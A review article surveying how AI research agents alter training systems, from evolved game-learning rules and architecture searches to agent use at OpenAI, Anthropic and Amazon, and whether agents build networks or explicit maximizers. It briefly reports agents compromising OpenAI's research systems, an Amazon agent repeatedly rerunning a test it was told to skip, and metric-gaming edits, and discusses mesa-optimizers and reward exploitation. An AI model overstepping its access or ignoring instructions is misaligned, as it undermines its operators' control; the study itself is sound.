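Testing each candidate balancing loss required training a model with 556 million parameters, so Lange and colleagues ran only 30 iterations. The score combined the model's prediction loss with its load imbalance. They then trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters and compared the new balancing loss with the original at three strengths. They report that the new loss did consistently better in prediction and on seven benchmarks, and that its advantage grew as they gave the balancing loss more weight.

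ShinkaEvolve altered what the router learns, but engineers can also balance experts without changing the loss. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) used OpenEvolve, an open-source code-search system, to improve the program that distributes a trained model's experts across processors when the model is in use. The new program balanced the load about as well as a leading laboratory's program and ran five times as fast. The search took five hours and cost less than $10. Much of the speedup came from replacing Python loops with operations on whole arrays.

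### Learning algorithms for games

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, has the most complete example of a rewritten update rule. It applies AlphaEvolve to counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method for games with hidden information such as poker.

CFR improves a strategy over many iterations. In each situation, it calculates the regret r for every action, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It adds each regret to that action's running total R, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If three actions have totals of 3, 1 and −2, their probabilities are 75%, 25% and 0%. The final answer is an average of the strategies from all iterations.

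AlphaEvolve could rewrite three pieces of code: how regrets accumulate, how they determine the next strategy, and how the strategies are averaged. The score was exploitability after 1,000 iterations on four small games. Exploitability is the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply. Li and colleagues then tested the evolved algorithm, VAD-CFR, on 14 more games. It had lower exploitability than every existing method on 15 of the 18 games.

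VAD-CFR was complicated, so the researchers removed its parts one at a time and kept three that mattered. They call the simplified algorithm WOP-CFR. In iteration t, it computes

R ← dR + r

probability ∝ max(0, dR + r/(1 + t/100))^1.5

The factor d shrinks old totals. For positive totals, d is t^1.5/(t^1.5 + 1), which is 0.999 at iteration 100, so they barely shrink. For negative totals, d is t^(−0.1)/(t^(−0.1) + 1), which is 0.39 at iteration 100, so less than 1% of an old negative total remains after five iterations. An action that did badly early on can therefore come back into use quickly.

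The second line counts the latest regret again, on the guess that the next one will be similar. Its exponent shifts probability towards the actions with the highest totals. Ignoring the extra regret term, totals of 3 and 1 give probabilities of about 84% and 16% instead of 75% and 25%. The third change leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average and weights later ones by t². Removing this delay from VAD-CFR made exploitability about 100 times as high on a typical test game. But 500 is half of the 1,000 iterations used for scoring, so it may not suit longer runs.

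WOP-CFR, a simplified version of VAD-CFR, was about six times as exploitable as the original on the four games that had guided the search, but 24% less exploitable on a typical test game. The discarded parts had mainly overfitted the algorithm to those four games.

The same pattern appeared in a second method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which builds a growing collection of strategies and decides how to mix them. AlphaEvolve's version blended several techniques with changing schedules. Li and colleagues reduced it to regret matching on centred payoffs,

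gᵢ = uᵢ − average(u)

where uᵢ is the expected payoff of strategy i. Strategies that do worse than average get negative values and soon drop out of the mix. This simpler algorithm, PM-PSRO, was about 13% less exploitable than AlphaEvolve's on a typical test game and had the lowest exploitability on 12 of the 18 games when compared with existing methods.

These are real changes to learning rules, but each evolved algorithm came from a single AlphaEvolve run. The experiments used no neural networks, and the games were small enough for exact calculation. Several ingredients extend earlier human-designed methods, which already discounted negative regrets and predicted the next regrets.

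### ASI-Arch and the choice of baseline

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention and, by the paper's count, discovered 105 state-of-the-art architectures. Linear attention replaces a language model's growing record of earlier tokens with a memory of fixed size, so long texts need much less computation.

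The label "state-of-the-art" is open to criticism. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports the same two totals, describes the 105 as designs that beat DeltaNet, an existing linear-attention model. A design can beat DeltaNet and still lose to newer models. Xu and colleagues also report that their best design's gain over DeltaNet was nearly three times that of Mamba2, another efficient model, but both gains could still be small.

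The count of 105 is weak evidence by itself. It is 5.9% of the experiments, and a test that passes 5% of worthless designs would have passed 89 even if every design were worthless. Larger trials of a few selected designs are stronger evidence, and ASI-Evolve chose five designs for such trials.

Another risk is that a new attention layer accidentally uses later tokens to predict earlier ones, which lowers the loss without improving the model. ASI-Evolve checks for this kind of leak. It also gives the agent about 150 notes from 100 research papers, so the search does not start from general knowledge alone.

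*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026) reports a search that uses stronger baselines. Agents evaluated 63 designs and selected Context-First DeltaNet, which adds a second, simpler memory to GDN2, a recent descendant of DeltaNet. For each token, the simpler memory updates first, and the main memory then corrects the remaining error. In the search, the design beat GDN2 and two other recent models, and the paper reports that it remained effective at 1.3 billion weights.

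This is an architecture change, even though the two memories have their own update rules. Those rules operate while the network reads a text, and the optimizer that trains the network's weights stays the same.

### What happens when the model may change anything?

Most of these projects confined the search to one component. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, however, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the language model a whole training codebase and accepted any idea for improving it, from new settings to new algorithms. An automated system turned each idea into code, ran it and returned the score. For the next batch, the model combined successful ideas or tried to depart from earlier ones.

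One task was to improve GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, when training a small model on maths problems. The other was to train a small language model, nanoGPT, to a target loss as quickly as possible. The search ran for ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round for GRPO and 80 for nanoGPT.

| Task | Original code | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths accuracy with GRPO | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
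| Training time for nanoGPT | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results come from very different groups. On the maths task, the search slightly beat the best student score in a Stanford course, where students had the same training time. On nanoGPT, its code took about nine times as long as the public speedrun record of December 2025.

Si and colleagues used a language model to help sort the ideas into hyperparameter ideas, which only require changing existing configuration options, and algorithmic ideas, which require new code.

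| Model | Task | Share of algorithmic ideas | Best hyperparameter idea | Best algorithmic idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GRPO | 95.0% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GRPO | 58.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | GRPO | 96.3% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | nanoGPT | 84.6% | Loss 3.195 | Loss 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | nanoGPT | 68.7% | Loss 3.208 | Loss 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | nanoGPT | 91.3% | Loss 3.147 | Loss 3.141 |

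Algorithmic ideas dominate Si and colleagues' count, whereas He and colleagues found that most accepted edits in an autoresearch-style loop were tuning. The two counts measure different things, because Si and colleagues counted everything the models proposed, not just accepted edits, and their algorithmic category includes new layers and new ways of choosing data as well as new learning rules.

Algorithmic changes were also riskier than hyperparameter changes. GPT-5's algorithmic ideas for nanoGPT averaged a loss of 3.894, much worse than the original 3.255, while its hyperparameter ideas averaged 3.254. Yet its best idea was algorithmic, and a loop that keeps only small, safe improvements would rarely reach a result this good.

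The best GRPO result counts as a hyperparameter idea, although it also relies on a different learning rule. Sonnet found that a simpler objective worked better in this setup. It still compared each answer's reward with the average for its group, but dropped GRPO's reweighting of answers that an earlier version of the model had produced and its limit on how far those answers' probabilities can move. Sonnet then tuned the settings precisely.

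Opus's best nanoGPT solution combined architecture changes, new settings and an average of weights saved during training. Si and colleagues did not test whether either winning solution works on other data or in larger models.

### Training a model to have better ideas

Si and colleagues also tried to improve the model that proposes ideas. They trained Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning, using each idea's measured result as the reward, or zero if its code failed.

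The average reward rose on both tasks, but the best idea in each batch did not improve. The model learned to repeat safe ideas. At the start, 51 of 128 nanoGPT ideas were one of two simple changes, swapping the type of normalisation layer or averaging saved weights, and by the end 119 were. The model also reasoned less before proposing an idea. Ideas that followed longer reasoning had failed more often, probably because they were more complex.

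The reward largely explains this. For nanoGPT it was 1 divided by the loss, so matching the original code earned 0.307 and crashing earned 0. The best solution from the evolutionary search would have earned 0.318, only 0.011 more than no improvement. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246. It would have risen by the same amount if every working idea had only matched the original code and the share of working ideas had risen from 63% to 80%.

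### Why the results are explicit algorithms

Evolutionary code search produces readable formulas and procedures because it stores, edits and compares programs. Its results therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent free to choose would write an algorithm or train a network to do the job.

The code that people let the model edit also largely determines the kind of change it makes. GPT-4 changed the objective in DiscoPOP and Eureka because people asked it for a loss or a reward and kept the rest of the training procedure fixed. AlphaEvolve produced a faster kernel because engineers gave it the tile-size rule to edit and measured running time. These projects show that language models can write useful learning rules, but people had already chosen the learning rule as the part to improve.

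Choosing the score can take more work than the search itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead to valid solutions. The starting program also affects the results. When ShinkaEvolve began with strong solutions to programming contests, its improvements often stayed close to them, even on problems where the best human solutions were much better.

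## What do agents change in working AI teams?

Google has named the components that AlphaEvolve rewrote. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about how much their researchers use agents than about what the agents change, but their accounts give some idea of the work the agents do.

### OpenAI: coding, troubleshooting and watching runs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares how long agents run with how long people work. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they ran for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of model output a day at OpenAI's public prices. Running time only loosely indicates useful work, because a researcher can run four agents on the same problem and use one result.

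OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a taxonomy from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. In January, the largest category was research and infrastructure code. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. The categories are too broad to show what the agents changed, since a new loss function and a faster data loader could both count as research and infrastructure code.

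The clearest change is in troubleshooting. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Agents still needed supervision on longer jobs. Someone intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Each researcher also ran more experiments than ever before, but OpenAI's computing power had grown significantly, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

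OpenAI says it discovered in July that agents had compromised its research systems. It temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions.

### Anthropic: four named cases

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

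| Case | What the agents did | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Crashing training jobs | Traced the crashes to one debugging flag and confirmed a fix | Infrastructure repair |
| Errors in Anthropic's API | Made over 800 fixes, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold | Product code |
| Speed test | Rewrote code that trains a small model | Systems |
| Weak supervision | Looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision | Training method, details not given |

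In the first case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of jobs. Claude tried one environment setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours, a search that would normally have taken two to three days. This work got training running again but didn't change how any model learns.

Anthropic repeats the speed test with each new model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real training speedups, because they depend on how slow the starting code is. Code that experts have already tuned has much less room for improvement. AlphaEvolve, for example, reduced Gemini's training time only slightly.

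The weak-supervision project comes closest to research on learning itself. Two people closed about 23% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

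Anthropic also tested whether models can choose the next step in an investigation. In 129 cases where a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 64% result therefore doesn't show that Claude usually chooses experiments better than the staff do.

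System cards, the documents that companies publish about new models, also report employees' opinions. In the card for Mythos Preview, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with the model as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had reviewed a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found it weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Even an accurate survey of this kind would measure only output and would not show which part of the training system had changed.

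### How much improvement does the money buy?

METR warns that reported contributions from agents, including AlphaEvolve's and those in the nanoGPT speedrun, are a biased sample because people are more likely to report successes. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that also counts the money agents spend on failed attempts.

An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it would achieve the same improvement as people. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

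METR used the speedrun to estimate the cost of human work. Two prolific contributors said in interviews that six of their records, which together improved the training time by 9.8%, had taken about 140 hours, or 14 hours per percentage point. A language model's estimates from the code, corrected to match the interviews, were similar. METR settled on 16 hours per 1% improvement, which comes to $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this up to $2,500.

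METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including processor time, to speed up a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their code. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and had a horizon of $3,300, the spending at which Opus and a person would both gain about 1.3%. With $10,000 of human work, the gain would be about 4%.

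These horizons are rough estimates. The horizon for Opus drops to $120 if a 1% gain costs people only $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. The agents also had constant access to 32 processors and used them inefficiently, so experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

METR lists ten main edits by the agents, none of which replaced the loss or the optimizer. Most of Opus's gain came from cutting the training schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390 and giving the last stage a larger share. GPT-5.5 rewrote the data loader after finding it slow, and averaged the output layer's weights over time. It tried about 650 variants, mostly different run lengths, averaging constants and testing intervals.

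The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". One of the rejected edits stopped updating a large part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. That saves time in this speedrun but is too specific to its target loss to be much use elsewhere.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a much fuller account of a working team in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*. They applied Karpathy's loop to two parts of Amazon's book recommendations and ran more than 220 experiments, including many that failed.

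The first system turns each book into 128 numbers, so that books the same customers buy end up close together. Its score, Recall@6, is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books. Engineers had reached 3.79% after four weeks of work.

| Who changed the system | Best Recall@6 | Relative to hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| Agent limited to settings and architecture | 3.73% | 0.98 |
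| Agent rewriting the whole script | 4.17% | 1.10 |
| The same, with a second agent repairing the code before each run | 5.48% | 1.45 |
| The same, with a third agent suggesting new directions | 6.90% | 1.82 |

Tuning did worse here than editing the whole script, unlike in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment. But Chandran and colleagues at Amazon introduced these arrangements one after another, and later runs started with notes from earlier ones. The team accepts that the extra iterations may explain some of the improvement. The 6.90% is also the best result over 11 evaluation dates, and the average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the hand-tuned score.

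The kept edits were of several kinds. The agent changed the architecture by adding cross-attention, and it fine-tuned the model that reads the books' descriptions. It switched to contrastive training with hard negatives, which teaches the model to separate related books from unrelated ones that look similar. This method already existed, but switching to it changed both the objective and the examples. The agent also varied the temperature, a setting of the contrastive loss, during training.

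The largest gain that the team credits to a single suggestion came from changing the inputs. The agent had spent five iterations combining already compressed features, with diminishing gains. The third agent said the problem was the input representation and suggested describing each book by its neighbours in the purchase records. Recall rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three iterations. Later work on these neighbourhood profiles, including a new way of combining them, raised it to 6.90%.

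The agent also fixed a problem nobody had assigned to it. Only about 17% of the books had a purchase link to another book, and the engineers' version left out the rest. While testing an unrelated loss, the agent noticed this in the data statistics and added a small network that places the missing books using only their text. The system could then recommend 5.8 times as many books, although wider coverage lowers recall somewhat.

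The second system gives each book a series of codes that place it in ever narrower groups. The agent could change only settings and architecture. It raised a score, which measures how similar the books in a group are, from 0.348 to 0.691. People then changed the inputs, and the best score reached 0.735.

Part of the agent's gain may be an artefact of the metric. Adding codes splits the books into smaller groups, and smaller groups are automatically more alike. The agent added codes, and many of the resulting groups held a single book. The team added requirements for genre and group size, but no run met all three criteria. Eventually, a person designed a separate step to sort the books after the model had finished.

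### What failed, and what it cost

An experiment on the first system cost hundreds of dollars and took 9 to 19 hours on several processors, so the 60 or more iterations probably cost tens of thousands of dollars in total. An experiment on the second system cost a few dollars and took under an hour.

Infrastructure problems ruined 18% of the first system's iterations. One bug left a single processor handling 70 million pieces of text for over ten hours while the others did nothing. The repairing agent, a response to such faults, corrected 14 bugs on its first use. On the second system, the scoring program kept running out of time, and 11 iterations in a row failed before a person stepped in.

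The agents also repeated experiments. The instructions for the second system said that 100 passes through the data caused overfitting and that the agent should not test this again. The agent tested it again at least six times, each time reasoning that circumstances had changed.

Chandran and colleagues estimate that the loops saved about eight weeks of engineering. That figure is hard to accept as it stands because it includes the time engineers would have spent on the wasted iterations and repeated tests. The results also don't show whether customers benefited, because both scores come from stored data and trials with real customers were still under way.

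### When the score or the comparison is wrong

Other teams that build recommenders have found that a gain on stored data may not appear with live users. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a loop that kept 10 of 64 experiments on one ranking model and 5 of 43 on another. Its score gave too much weight to easy cases, where users were plainly heading for a particular page, and the gains did not reliably carry over to the live product. A redesigned version kept 325 of 1,097 candidates on the first model, which raised the share kept from 16% to 30%. Some of that increase probably came from code that worked more often, since the share of malformed edits fell from about a third to under 1%.

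*RecEvolve* (2026) names two successful changes to a production recommender. One was weighting by watch time, which is closest to a data change, and the other was an architecture change, a published type of layer called DCN V2. The RecEvolve system also looked for shortcuts in its metrics.

A faulty comparison can also make a team discard a good idea. In *Verify, Don't Trust* (2026), an agent working on video search reported that a new component had lowered the hit rate by 22 percentage points. Both versions were supposed to use a cut-off of 600, and their written settings looked identical, but the old version was using 3,000. The error caused no crash. The team exposed it by changing the declared cut-off from 600 to 1, which should have had a drastic effect but moved the hit rate by only about half a point.

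Noise can produce the opposite mistake, especially when the agent is searching for a new objective. *EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) used a public dataset of hotel searches and at first let the language model change only the training objective. The new objectives looked better on the data used to select them, but almost all of the gains turned out to be noise when tested on held-out data. Changing the objective alone offered too little room for improvement on this task. When the model could also change the features, the type of predictor and the way predictions were combined, all three runs beat a well-tuned conventional ranker.

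### How much algorithmic progress comes from agents?

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has access to evidence that outsiders don't. If he is right, better methods have mattered more than increases in computing power, and agents that improve methods could have a large effect.

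But Kaplan does not say how much of the progress came from agents. The term "algorithmic progress" usually covers anything that gets more capability from the same computing power, which can include better data, architecture and settings as well as new learning rules.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's attempt to estimate, from inside Anthropic, how much AI contributes to the company's progress. On an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. At 80%, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, or a little under two-fifths of the current pace. That share would include the time agents save by fixing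 crashed jobs and writing routine code, so it does not measure how many better algorithms they have found.

Most of the evidence that could settle what agents change in working AI teams is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That would include a valuable new learning rule but not a repaired debugging flag. Company reports may therefore exaggerate how often agents succeed and still leave out the agents' most important changes.

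## Do agents build trained networks or hand-written decision programs?

A research agent building a game player or robot controller can train a network whose weights determine each action, or it can write a program that computes the action directly. Some of these programs are explicit maximizers, meaning their code assigns a value to each outcome and searches for the action with the highest value.

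### Where the objective sits

Almost every machine learning project has a number to maximise or minimise, but that number can be used for quite different purposes. Suppose an agent is building a chess player.

| Where the objective sits | Example | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| The score that guides the agent's search | Share of games won against a fixed opponent | Which version of the code the agent keeps |
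| The loss in the training code | Disagreement between the network's moves and an expert's | How the weights change |
| The decision procedure of the finished player | +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, compared across possible continuations | Which move the player makes |

A product is an explicit maximizer only if its own decision procedure contains an objective. The scheduling formula that AlphaEvolve wrote for Google's data centres is a simple example, because the scheduler uses it to compute a value for every machine and picks the machine with the highest value. A chess network trained to copy an expert was optimized against a loss, and the agent that built it worked toward a score, but the finished network may choose its moves without comparing outcomes.

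### Does a network pursue its training loss?

The loss is part of the training script, which doesn't run when people use the network. During training, the loss measures only the network's behaviour on the training examples, and different internal procedures can produce the same behaviour on those examples.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. If the marked squares in every training board lie along the top wall, a network that pushes boxes to marked squares and one that pushes boxes to the top wall could make identical moves on all of these boards. Their losses would then be equal, so the loss can't be used to choose between them. They would behave differently on a board with its marked squares in the middle.

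Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider the possibility that a trained network itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective might differ from the training loss, and they call this the inner alignment problem. A mesa-optimizer would behave as a maximizer, but nobody could find its objective by reading the code.

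The main reply is that training may never produce such a search, because a large collection of learned rules of thumb could do equally well. Hubinger and colleagues call their work speculative and accept that the problem disappears if mesa-optimizers are very unlikely and nobody builds them on purpose.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation led to it, but that the trained network doesn't necessarily aim at reward. Turner gives the example of an agent that receives reward for eating pizza. A "reward optimizer" would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward, whereas a network that had only learned to seek pizza would choose the pizza.

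Critics reply that this depends on the algorithm. If a system plans by predicting each option's reward and choosing the highest, reward is its target. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly instead of planning with a model of the environment. Critics also cite language models that exploit flaws in their reward, but that evidence is ambiguous. A model could exploit a flaw because it predicts what will earn reward or because training strengthened the habit.

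*Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the success metric used in training from the states that an agent aims for. Once training stops, only those target states still guide the agent's actions. If the system keeps learning while in use, training on the metric continues while the agent pursues those states.

### A solver teaches a network to play Sokoban

The Sokoban task in AI4AI-Bench starts with a three-billion-parameter language model that solves 60 of the 512 hidden boards. Training it with the original GRPO code raises the total to 87, while five submissions solved all 512.

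According to Chi and colleagues, the agents behind the perfect scores generated many boards, labelled every step with its optimal move, and fine-tuned the network on these labels. Breadth-first search is a practical way to find optimal moves on small boards. It lists every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on until all the boxes are in place. The usual fine-tuning loss then measures how closely the network agrees with the solver and has no term for solving the puzzle.

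When a network learns to copy a solver, its errors are known to compound. If it picks the right move 98% of the time, it gets through 30 moves without a mistake only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). After a mistake, it may face a position missing from the training data because the solver would never have reached it. Some mistakes also can't be undone, because the player can push boxes but not pull them.

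One agent addressed this with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The agent let the network play, recorded the correct move for each position the network reached, and added these examples to the training data. The network could then learn what to do after its own mistakes.

In this case, the agent's search score was the share of practice boards solved, and the training loss measured how closely the network agreed with an explicit solver. The finished player was the trained network, which contained neither the score nor the loss.

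### The task often decides the form

The agents could not have submitted the solver itself, though it might have played just as well without any training. The task accepts only a merged model that loads in Hugging Face's format, which the evaluator runs on the hidden boards, so a solver would have scored zero.

Another Sokoban task, RSI-Bench's *A solver for recursive Sokoban*, instead requires the agent to write a search program in Rust. In this version, boxes can contain rooms, including the room the player is standing in, and the task supplies the rules as code. A robotics task in the same suite requires a trained policy. The agent gets recordings of a three-fingered robot pushing a cube, and the grader tests the agent's saved checkpoint on new episodes.

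PostTrainBench and most of AI4AI-Bench require a trained model, which partly explains why their submissions contain no hand-written maximizers. The absence does not show that agents prefer networks or that they could not write a good decision program.

### Writing a game's rules as code

Google DeepMind has tested the opposite approach, in which a language model writes a program and a planner uses it to choose moves. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a game's rules in plain language and records of five games played with random moves. The model wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, calculate the next position, identify whose turn it is and return each player's reward. They call this program a code world model.

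The recorded games serve as the tests. If the program predicts the wrong position after a recorded move, the error goes back to the language model, which revises the code. This continues until every test passes or the model has used up its 500 attempts.

The planner is Monte Carlo tree search, an established algorithm that people supplied. Before each move, it simulates 1,000 continuations using the written rules. Within a simulation, it picks the move with the highest value of

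Q + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, n is how often the planner has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1.41 and there are two moves. One has averaged 0.6 over 60 tries and the other 0.5 over 10. Their values are about 0.98 and 1.42, so the planner tries the second move next, because its true quality is less certain.

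When a simulation reaches a new position, the planner estimates its value by playing random moves to the end of the game. For some games, it instead uses a value function that the language model wrote. The finished player explicitly maximizes rewards written in code, using search to pick its moves, and the language model takes no part in the actual game.

### Planning against direct play

Lehrach and colleagues compared the planner with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing each move itself. The planner matched or beat Gemini in nine of ten games. The researchers invented four of the games so that the model could not have seen them. The table gives the results for seven games, with 200 matches each.

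| Game | Planner won | Drawn | Gemini won | Planner's wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 166 | 8 | 26 | 16 |
| Hand of War (new, hidden information) | 68 | 14 | 118 | 16 |

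A player forfeited if it failed to give a legal move in time, and the software did not tell players which moves were legal. The backgammon result therefore shows that Gemini could not reliably produce legal moves, but it is not evidence of poor strategy. Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are better evidence about planning because nearly all of those games ended normally.

Gin rummy shows even more clearly how forfeits can inflate a win rate. Gemini never wrote fully correct rules within the 500 attempts, yet the planner using its rules won almost every match because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of them. The same planner forfeited 94% of its games against a planner that had the true rules.

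The advantage in Connect Four also holds for newer models. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and the planner won 29 games to 1 against the same language model playing directly. All the study's runs together cost about $2 in model use.

### A planner and a network with the same rules

The code world models also allow a more direct comparison between the two kinds of product. Lehrach and colleagues trained small networks with PPO for ten million steps, using the written rules as the training environment, and then had the networks play against the planner.

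The planner won all 200 games in Connect Four, 196 of 200 in backgammon and 192 of 200 in generalised chess. The network was clearly faster, because it needs no simulations once trained.

Results were mixed in games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards. The network did better at Bargaining and Hand of War, while the planner did better at Quadranto and Leduc poker. But in Hand of War, 72 of the network's 132 wins were forfeits by the planner.

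The comparison favours the planner because the networks trained only against an opponent that moved at random. A network trained against stronger opponents would probably have done better. The planner's wins show that search was an easy way to use correct rules, but they don't rule out that a trained network could match it.

### Maximising over the wrong rules

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that once a game's rules are in code, Monte Carlo tree search can use them without further training. If the coded rules are wrong, a planner with the right objective can still choose bad moves because its program predicts the wrong consequences.

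Aguilar Martín tested this with a small war game in which a tiebreak compares the players' remaining pieces when the game reaches its move limit. The tiebreak decides 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. A program that omits the tiebreak can pass every test based on random games, and it matched the true rules on at least 98% of the positions the planner visited. But the planner using it scored 40.4%, counting draws as half a win, compared with 49.5% for one with the full rules.

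The expected harm from a missing rule depends on how many random games the tests include:

harm = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ

where r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule and N is the number of games. The play cost here is 0.091, the difference between the two scores. With five games, the chance of missing the tiebreak is 0.975⁵, or 88%, so the expected harm is about 0.080. With 100 games, it falls to about 0.007.

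The language models translated the rules they received into code, but they did not infer a rule missing from their instructions, even when they saw more example games in which it applied. Completing the written rules was more effective than adding examples.

### Policies written as programs

A program can also choose actions without simulating a game's future. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, write complete policies for 16 single-player text games. The model revised the code for each game over up to 256 rounds, using the program's failed actions and reward as feedback. The table compares the finished programs with larger language models playing the games directly. The maximum reward is 1.

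| Game | Written program | GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg jumping | 1.000 | 0.429 | 0.682 |
| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 | 0.378 |
| Fifteen puzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 | 0.103 |
| Sokoban | 0.850 | 0.867 | 0.700 |
| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Bandit (choosing between uncertain payoffs) | 0.459 | 1.000 | 0.201 |
| Average of all 16 games | 0.870 | 0.844 | 0.707 |

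The small lead over GPT-5.2 comes entirely from the first three games. GPT-5.2 did better in five others and tied in the remaining eight. The program also had many rounds of practice at each game, while the larger models had none. The program's advantage in cost is more decisive, since running the finished programs cost almost nothing and the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640.

The Minesweeper program combines fixed rules with maximization. It first uses the numbers on the board to find squares that must be safe. If there are none, it estimates the risk of each unopened square and picks the lowest. For example, a clue that requires one more mine among four unknown squares implies a risk of 25% for each of them. If another clue implies 50% for the same square, the program averages the two and gets 37.5%. This part of the program is an explicit maximizer because it picks the square with the highest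 estimated chance of being safe, though it considers only the next move.

Other successful programs contain no value function at all. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had a language model write controllers for Atari games from the positions and speeds of the objects on screen. An early controller for Pong moved the paddle to the ball's current height and often arrived late. The revised one aimed for

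target height = current height + 5 × vertical speed

so for a ball at height 100 that moves 3 units per step, it aims for 115. This revision, together with a smaller tolerance around the target, raised the score from −8 to +18. A language model choosing every action itself scored −17.

Planning with written rules also did badly. WorldCoder, which writes a model of the game and plans with it, scored −19 in Pong and scored lower than the simple controllers in all six Atari games. PPO scored higher than the controllers in three of the games, but only after 20 million steps of practice, whereas the Pong controller had needed about 25,000. The scores are each method's best episode in a run, which can overstate the typical performance of a method whose results vary a lot.

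### Between a network and a program

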